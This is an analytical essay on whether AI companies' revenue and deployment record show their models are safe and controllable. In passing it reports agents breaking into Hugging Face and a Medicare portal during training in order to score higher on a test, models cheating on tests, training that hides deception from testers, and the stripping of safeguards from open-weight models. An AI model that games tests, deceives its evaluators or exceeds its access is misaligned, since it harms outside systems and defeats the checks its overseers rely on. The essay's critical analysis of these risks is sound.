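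Some distrust probably makes AI safer to use, because people who expect mistakes look for them. If people stop checking after a long run of good answers, each remaining mistake will do more harm, even if the model makes fewer of them.

### Cheap models that companies can't easily trace

American companies have also adopted Chinese AI models despite warnings about security. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, modify them and run them on their own computers. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into why companies choose these models. They attribute the choice to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

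The investigators obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies were using the Chinese models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. These are sensible reasons to buy a product, and the companies' internal evaluation records, which the committees reviewed, suggest that they had at least tested the models. But according to the report, the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

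The chairmen compare this to the case of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. In 2012 another House committee warned that their equipment threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison shows that buyers may ignore a security warning when a product is affordable and works. It doesn't prove that the warning was correct. The government had the equipment removed because of what it might allow China to do, and neither the phone companies' satisfaction nor the cost of removal is evidence about that.

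The price may be a poor guide to what the models cost to make. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with the help of state funds and subsidised computing power. General Electric similarly accepted losses on its early reactors. In both cases, buying could be rational at the price offered, but the resulting adoption would reflect the subsidy as well as the merits of the technology.

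Some objections concern harm to people who never chose to use the models. The report describes a reported attack on several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It also warns that users can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A company may have no trouble using such a model to answer customers' questions while someone else uses a modified copy to break into a bank. This objection applies to any sufficiently capable open-weight model, whatever country it comes from.

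The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) argues for a policy as well as presenting an investigation, and its press release said that China was trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. There are good arguments on the other side. A company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its customers' data to the developer. It can also keep using a version it has tested, whereas a developer can change a model it hosts overnight. Independent researchers can also examine a downloaded model more closely than one they can only use online.

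Open weights make it much harder to build an operating record. Somebody can download a model once, modify it, rename it and put it into other products whose users don't know where it came from. The original developer may receive no money from these products and no reports when something goes wrong. Thousands of companies could therefore be using a model that brings in almost no revenue, and nobody would be able to count its tasks or its failures.

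## Arguments from commercial success in AI strategy

People who disagree about how fast to develop AI often appeal to its commercial success. Some expect customers to force developers to make AI safe, and others treat the record so far as a reason to keep going.

### Whether markets produce alignment

In 2023 the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Haydn Belfield each argued that companies would have to make their models safe in order to sell them. Their first premise is that customers and governments won't accept a powerful model that might seriously misbehave. Their second is that companies can't win their acceptance without solving the alignment problem. If both are true, companies pursuing profit will produce aligned AI.

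Aschenbrenner's argument relied on society at large as much as on customers. He compared AI to Covid, which most people ignored at first, though whole countries locked down within weeks. He asked whether anybody would be allowed to release a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and thought "probably not" would be an unacceptable answer to whether a system might go wrong.

A stronger version of the argument does not rely on government action. *Senses of Alignment By Default*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the view that ordinary commercial incentives will prevent the release of dangerously misaligned systems, at least until aligned systems are powerful enough to help contain the rest. The post calls this more plausible for today's systems, whose harms are easy to see, than for later ones, whose harms might be delayed, diffuse or catastrophic.

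Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that Dario Amodei found "synergies" between Anthropic's safety research and what businesses wanted to buy. Amodei also thinks that selling to businesses rewards a company for doing their work properly, whereas relying on advertising rewards it for making its product addictive. An executive at Salesforce, a business software company, told Kahn that its customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

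Some buyers pay for some kinds of safety, but it is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on safety. Kahn reports that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better, especially coding. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft for its handling of spreadsheets and presentations. When Kate Jensen, a former head of sales at Anthropic, described why customers trusted Claude, she talked about whether it did what they had asked, which is a matter of reliability that a buyer can check within a day.

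Critics of Aschenbrenner and Belfield objected that customers reward a model for appearing to do what they want. Suppose a developer can spend $50 million to remove a model's tendency to deceive people, or $5 million on training that removes only the deceptions its testers can recognise. If customers can't tell the resulting models apart, the cheaper method saves $45 million and probably some time. Training that hides a fault may also increase everyone's confidence in the model.

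Aschenbrenner would reply that governments and the press can demand tests that customers can't run. He was right that people would start paying attention. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a surge of public and congressional outrage in September 2026. But *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed a law on AI by October, and that the standards AI executives had just agreed to at the White House were voluntary.

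The argument also concerns only what companies may release. Rules about release could not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, because the break-ins happened during training and testing. Rules about development are harder to write and enforce.

### Competition between misaligned models

Competition might protect users even if no company can build an aligned model. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions, a person who consults several misaligned models can do almost as well as someone with a perfectly aligned one.

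Their main condition is that the models' biases roughly cancel. Let u be the value to the user of a given action in a given situation, and let U₁ to U_k be its value to each of k AI providers. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant c, such that in every case

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε

So some weighted average of the providers' goals must match the user's goals to within a small error, ε. The set of all weighted averages of the providers' goals is their convex hull.

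Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose one drug is worth 0.6 to a patient and another 0.5, and each model adds 0.3 to the value of its sponsor's drug. The first model's values are then 0.9 and 0.5, and the second's are 0.6 and 0.8. The averages are 0.75 and 0.65. Both are exactly 0.15 above the true values, so ε is zero and the averages rank the drugs correctly, although the second model's values alone don't.

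The doctor doesn't need to calculate this average, or even know the weights. In the game that Collina and colleagues analyse, each provider first fixes how its model will converse, much as a developer does when it releases a model. The user sees how the models behave, decides how to question them, and then acts. The theorem covers every Nash equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which no provider could do better by changing only its own model.

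The proof imagines that one provider switches to the model a perfectly aligned company would have released. The user would then do at least as well as with that aligned model by itself. Collina and colleagues assume that the result is the same whichever provider switches, which is true if the honest model can teach the user her best action, since she will take it no matter who taught her. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their values can't rise either. But that average follows the user's own value to within ε, both before and after the switch. She could therefore gain at most 2ε, which means that she already has at least

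(value with a perfectly aligned model) − 2ε

If an aligned model would give her 0.90 and ε is 0.05, competition guarantees her 0.80.

If all the models hid a fact that would help the user, at least one provider would usually gain by revealing it. This doesn't hold when the providers share a bias. Suppose some patients would do 0.1 better without a drug, and each of two companies sells to half of the patients who get one. A prescription is then worth an average of 0.15 extra to each company, which is more than the 0.1 it loses because it cares about the patient. Neither company would gain by having its model reveal that the patient should go untreated.

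AI developers may well share biases of this kind. They train their models in similar ways, often on what people like to hear, and averaging several flattering models produces another flattering model. The theorem also protects only the user. If she wants to do something that harms other people, competition helps her do it. The theorem also assumes that the models only talk and the user takes all the actions, so it doesn't cover an agent that acts on somebody's computers itself.

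Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of models can match human values better than any single model. They wrote instructions for a language model that stood in for the human, had it judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, and used 100 rewordings of the instructions to create imperfectly aligned AIs. They ran two similar tests, one using the average ratings people gave films as the target and the other using individual people's answers to opinion polls. In all three tests, the best mixture was substantially closer to the target than any single model.

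A mixture can never do worse than the best single model, because it can give that model all the weight, so the size of the improvement is what matters. The ethical test was also fairly easy, because rewording the same instructions produces errors scattered around the right answer, and scattered errors tend to cancel. The polling result is more impressive, because nobody had designed the models' opinions to surround those of the people polled. In a separate simulation of competing providers, users always did at least as well as the theory predicted. The theory is a good argument for keeping several independent developers in business, but their combined sales don't show whether their biases cancel.

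### Learning from release

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models to the public and learning from their use how to make the next one safer. It argues that laboratory tests miss faults that real use reveals, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery, and that these faults do less damage in a weak model than in a strong one. Releasing models in small steps should therefore be safer than developing them in secret and releasing a very powerful one all at once. It also gives schools, employers and governments time to adapt.

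This is a better argument than simply pointing to sales, since it treats use as a way of finding faults and not as proof that there are none. But it works only if failures are visible and survivable. Suppose each failure does damage H, and has a probability d of leading somebody to discover the fault. The expected damage by the time of the discovery is

H ÷ d

A fault is cheap to discover when it is easy to notice and does little damage. If each failure costs $1,000 and one in ten leads people to discover the fault, discovery costs $10,000 on average. If only one in 100,000 does, perhaps because victims blame something else, discovery costs $100 million. If a single failure does $200 billion of damage, discovery costs at least that much, even if everyone notices the fault immediately.

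Sam Altman now accepts much of this objection. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in an October 2026 interview he said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. He would not accept severe restrictions on access even if they prevented every scam and major hack, because he thinks people will do far more good than harm with the technology, and because the restrictions would deny them its power and benefits. He would accept bounded risks that people understand, but not catastrophic ones. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that he had told the United Nations Security Council in September that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable.

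The distinction is sensible, but someone has to decide which kind of risk a model poses before releasing it, and records of earlier use may not help. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman argues that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can monitor and control the model and that it follows human intent. He would therefore rely on evidence gathered before release for the worst risks, which leaves iterative deployment as a method for lesser ones.

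Learning from deployment in steps also takes time between releases. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face breach, Altman said developers might have to pace AI so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels". A company that releases its next model before anyone has understood the last one's failures doesn't learn much from deploying in steps.

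### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* offers a different reason for confidence. They argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, partly because of regulation and partly because they want to see it work on lower-stakes tasks first. If so, adoption in those fields is some evidence that a system is safe, because it has to meet a high standard first. A hospital's decision to let a model choose treatments would be much better evidence than a million people's decision to let it write birthday messages.

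They have good historical evidence that adoption can be slow. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a list they helped compile of about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple methods that were decades old. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and ways of working around it.

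Safety requirements also explain why some kinds of AI improve slowly. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, could become better than any human at chess in hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars learn in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This process took more than two decades because each round of practice had to be safe enough for public roads.

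Some current use fits their account. The American companies that adopted Chinese models used them for customer assistance, coding and stocktaking, where most errors have minor consequences. Waymo expanded into new cities only gradually. Other use has spread faster than their account suggests, including in consequential areas such as clinical trials and the software that trains the next generation of AI. Kahn reports that by December 2025 Claude was drafting about 90% of Anthropic's code. He also describes a system that the drug company Novo Nordisk built around Claude, which cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 or 15 minutes.

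Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these tasks are less risky than they sound. Anthropic's engineers check and edit the code, and compiling a report on a trial is different from deciding whether a drug works. This is fair, but it also shows how hard the filter is to apply from outside, because a field can be dangerous while the particular task is easy to check. A list of hospitals, banks and drug companies among a model's customers is therefore weak evidence of what they trust it to do.

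A deeper problem is that organisations are careful about harm they expect to suffer themselves. A company that gives an agent access to the internet may have little to lose if the agent damages somebody else's website. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly from deployment rather than development. That looks less convincing after 2026, when agents that developers had not yet sold to anyone broke into outside systems. The developers' own testing could count as deployment, but it happened quickly, with weak safeguards and no gradual handover.

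Their argument is therefore strongest in fields like aviation and driverless taxis, where the operator pays for accidents and a regulator can stop it from operating. They never claimed that markets alone would ensure safety. They warned that adoption in consequential tasks might happen too fast for regulators to intervene in time, and they wanted people to keep measuring its speed.

### What revenue proved to the sceptics

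Some sceptics used to say that language models made too many mistakes to become a profitable business. Their opponents now point to sales, arguing that businesses wouldn't keep paying enormous sums for AI if the models weren't reliable enough to be useful.

Anthropic's revenue refutes the prediction about demand. According to Kahn, the company told investors in August 2025 that it might take in as much as $26 billion in 2026. By mid-2026, its annualised revenue had probably passed twice that. Free trials and curiosity can't explain spending on that scale, and many customers could measure the results.

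Kahn cites forecasts that Anthropic would spend $2.8 billion more than it took in during 2025 and would break even only in 2028. A sceptic could still say that customers like AI at a price that doesn't cover its costs, but that objection is now about the cost of computing rather than whether the models are too unreliable for anyone to want.

How reliable a model has to be depends on what its mistakes cost. If a completed task is worth V to the customer, a mistake costs L, and the price of using the model is small, the model is worth using as long as its error rate is below

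V ÷ (V + L)

For a task worth $20 on which a mistake costs $50, the limit on the error rate is about 29%. If a mistake costs $5,000, the limit is 0.4%. Customers start with the first kind of task, so a model can earn a great deal while remaining far too unreliable for the second. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap, and they saw it as a major obstacle to useful agents. Sales show either that the gap has narrowed or that customers have found plenty of tasks that tolerate the model's errors. The calculation counts only the customer's own loss, L, so a mistake that costs a stranger $5,000 doesn't affect it.

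Companies do run into the technology's limits. Kahn describes what happened when Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run vending machines in Anthropic's offices. The model told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, gave a 25% discount to Anthropic's staff, who were almost its only customers, and stocked tungsten cubes. Anthropic's models have improved a great deal since, but its revenue was already growing quickly when Sonnet 3.7 ran the machines.

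Commercial success does not settle whether people can control the models, because ordinary work rarely tests that. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, knows both the company's sales and its research. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

The sceptics' failure also does not count against people who fear losing control of AI. Most of these people expected AI to become extremely useful, since a useless system would be no threat. They predicted commercial success, so it is hardly evidence that they were wrong.

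### Whether a good record applies to stronger models

All these arguments become weaker if the next models behave differently from the ones people have used. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours by November.

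Growth may slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that the pace had risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, and expected it to fall back in 2026 or 2027. The pace had not fallen by November.

The first argument for continuity is that each new model usually comes from the same developer as the last, with similar training and many of the same tests and safeguards. Developers also apply lessons from earlier failures. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the most capable recent agents broke the fewest rules. If there is no sharp line between today's AI and more general AI, customers and regulators can keep shaping models in small steps, as they have so far.

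Small steps can add up, though, even if the model's behaviour never changes. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake for every 1,000 hours of work, measured in the time a person would have taken. It makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of one-hour tasks. At the same rate, it makes one in about 2.7% of 27-hour tasks, where a person checking only the end result may find it harder to spot.

Those who expect stronger models to behave differently argue that weak models have had few opportunities to do serious harm. A model that can't get past its developer's security will have a perfect record of staying inside it, whether or not it would leave if it could. Because that record is equally likely either way, it isn't evidence of what a stronger model would do. Years of ordinary chatbot use without a break-in couldn't show what agents would do once they were able to break in.

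Defenders of continuity can point out that the motive in the Hugging Face case was familiar. Axios reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and weaker models had cheated on tests for years. The earlier cheating was some warning, although the same tendency could now do more damage. A model's small faults may therefore be a better guide to its successor than the many tasks it did well, much as the space shuttle's scorched O-rings were more informative about its risks than its safe landings were.

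The work people give the models is changing too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress with an employee's career. A new employee fixes a fault someone else has described, a more experienced one receives a goal and works out how to reach it, and the most senior decide which problems deserve attention. A good record in the first kind of job is partly due to the person who wrote the instructions and checked the result, so it may not hold if the company removes that person.

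Models are still weaker at this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told the reporters that he wasn't surprised. This suggests that people will keep making the most important decisions for a while. But failure is also hardest to define in open-ended work, so when companies do hand it to models, they will find it harder to build up a useful record.

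Estimates of how long this will take differ widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that without a deliberate slowdown a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI. Until November, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. If they are right, people will play a much smaller part in developing future models, and the record of models that people designed and tested will be a poor guide to those later ones.

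In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He looked at the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, and compared projections from METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on real research tasks. The projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At tenfold growth a year, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of about 18 months. Naam expects a longer delay because he found the gap was widening. His figures are a good reason to distrust precise dates. A delay would give people more time to collect other evidence, but it wouldn't make an old record apply to a model that can do new things.

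### The call to slow down

In 2026 several AI industry leaders decided they needed that time. Fortune (2026) reports that in July staff from rival companies signed a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

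A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown himself. He explained that Anthropic had always looked for a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. The company meant to show that it could be careful and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety, which he called a "race to the top". He had become convinced that this wasn't enough, and that capabilities would have to advance more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He also wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make the risks worse. The essay qualifies his remarks about synergies, which is striking because Anthropic's sales had never been higher.

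Berkowitz reports that Amodei fears a swarm of rogue agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees to check the company's safety procedures and report incidents. He asked other companies to do the same, and called for democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

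Altman replied the same day in a post reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. He later added that pacing did not mean stopping. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman named two dangers, losing control of powerful systems and letting a few organisations control them. The second helps explain why he and Amodei still disagree about regulation. Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release, while Altman worries more about restricting people's access.

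Altman also admitted that the new focus on safety would have drawbacks. He thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's prediction that companies would need society's confidence as well as their customers' money.

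Others rejected the idea. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI developers use, told them to "run as fast as you can", as Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A slowdown could protect the companies already in front, so their support for one doesn't prove good motives, but it is still evidence about what they believe. If they thought their sales had shown that larger models would be safe, the obvious reply to Coxon would have been to say so, and neither Amodei nor Altman did.

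Public agreement may not change much, because each developer might prefer that everyone slowed down but still gain by continuing at full speed whatever the others did. Outside evaluators could help by showing each company whether its rivals were keeping their word. METR's figures from November show no slowdown, though many of the models it tested must have been well into development before the September promises.

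A modest slowdown could still make real use more informative. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach. Time horizons, the length of task that the best models can handle, double every 3.6 months, so they grow by about 40% in 54 days. If doubling took twice as long, they would grow by about 19%, and investigators would be applying what they learned from the breach to models more like the one that caused it.
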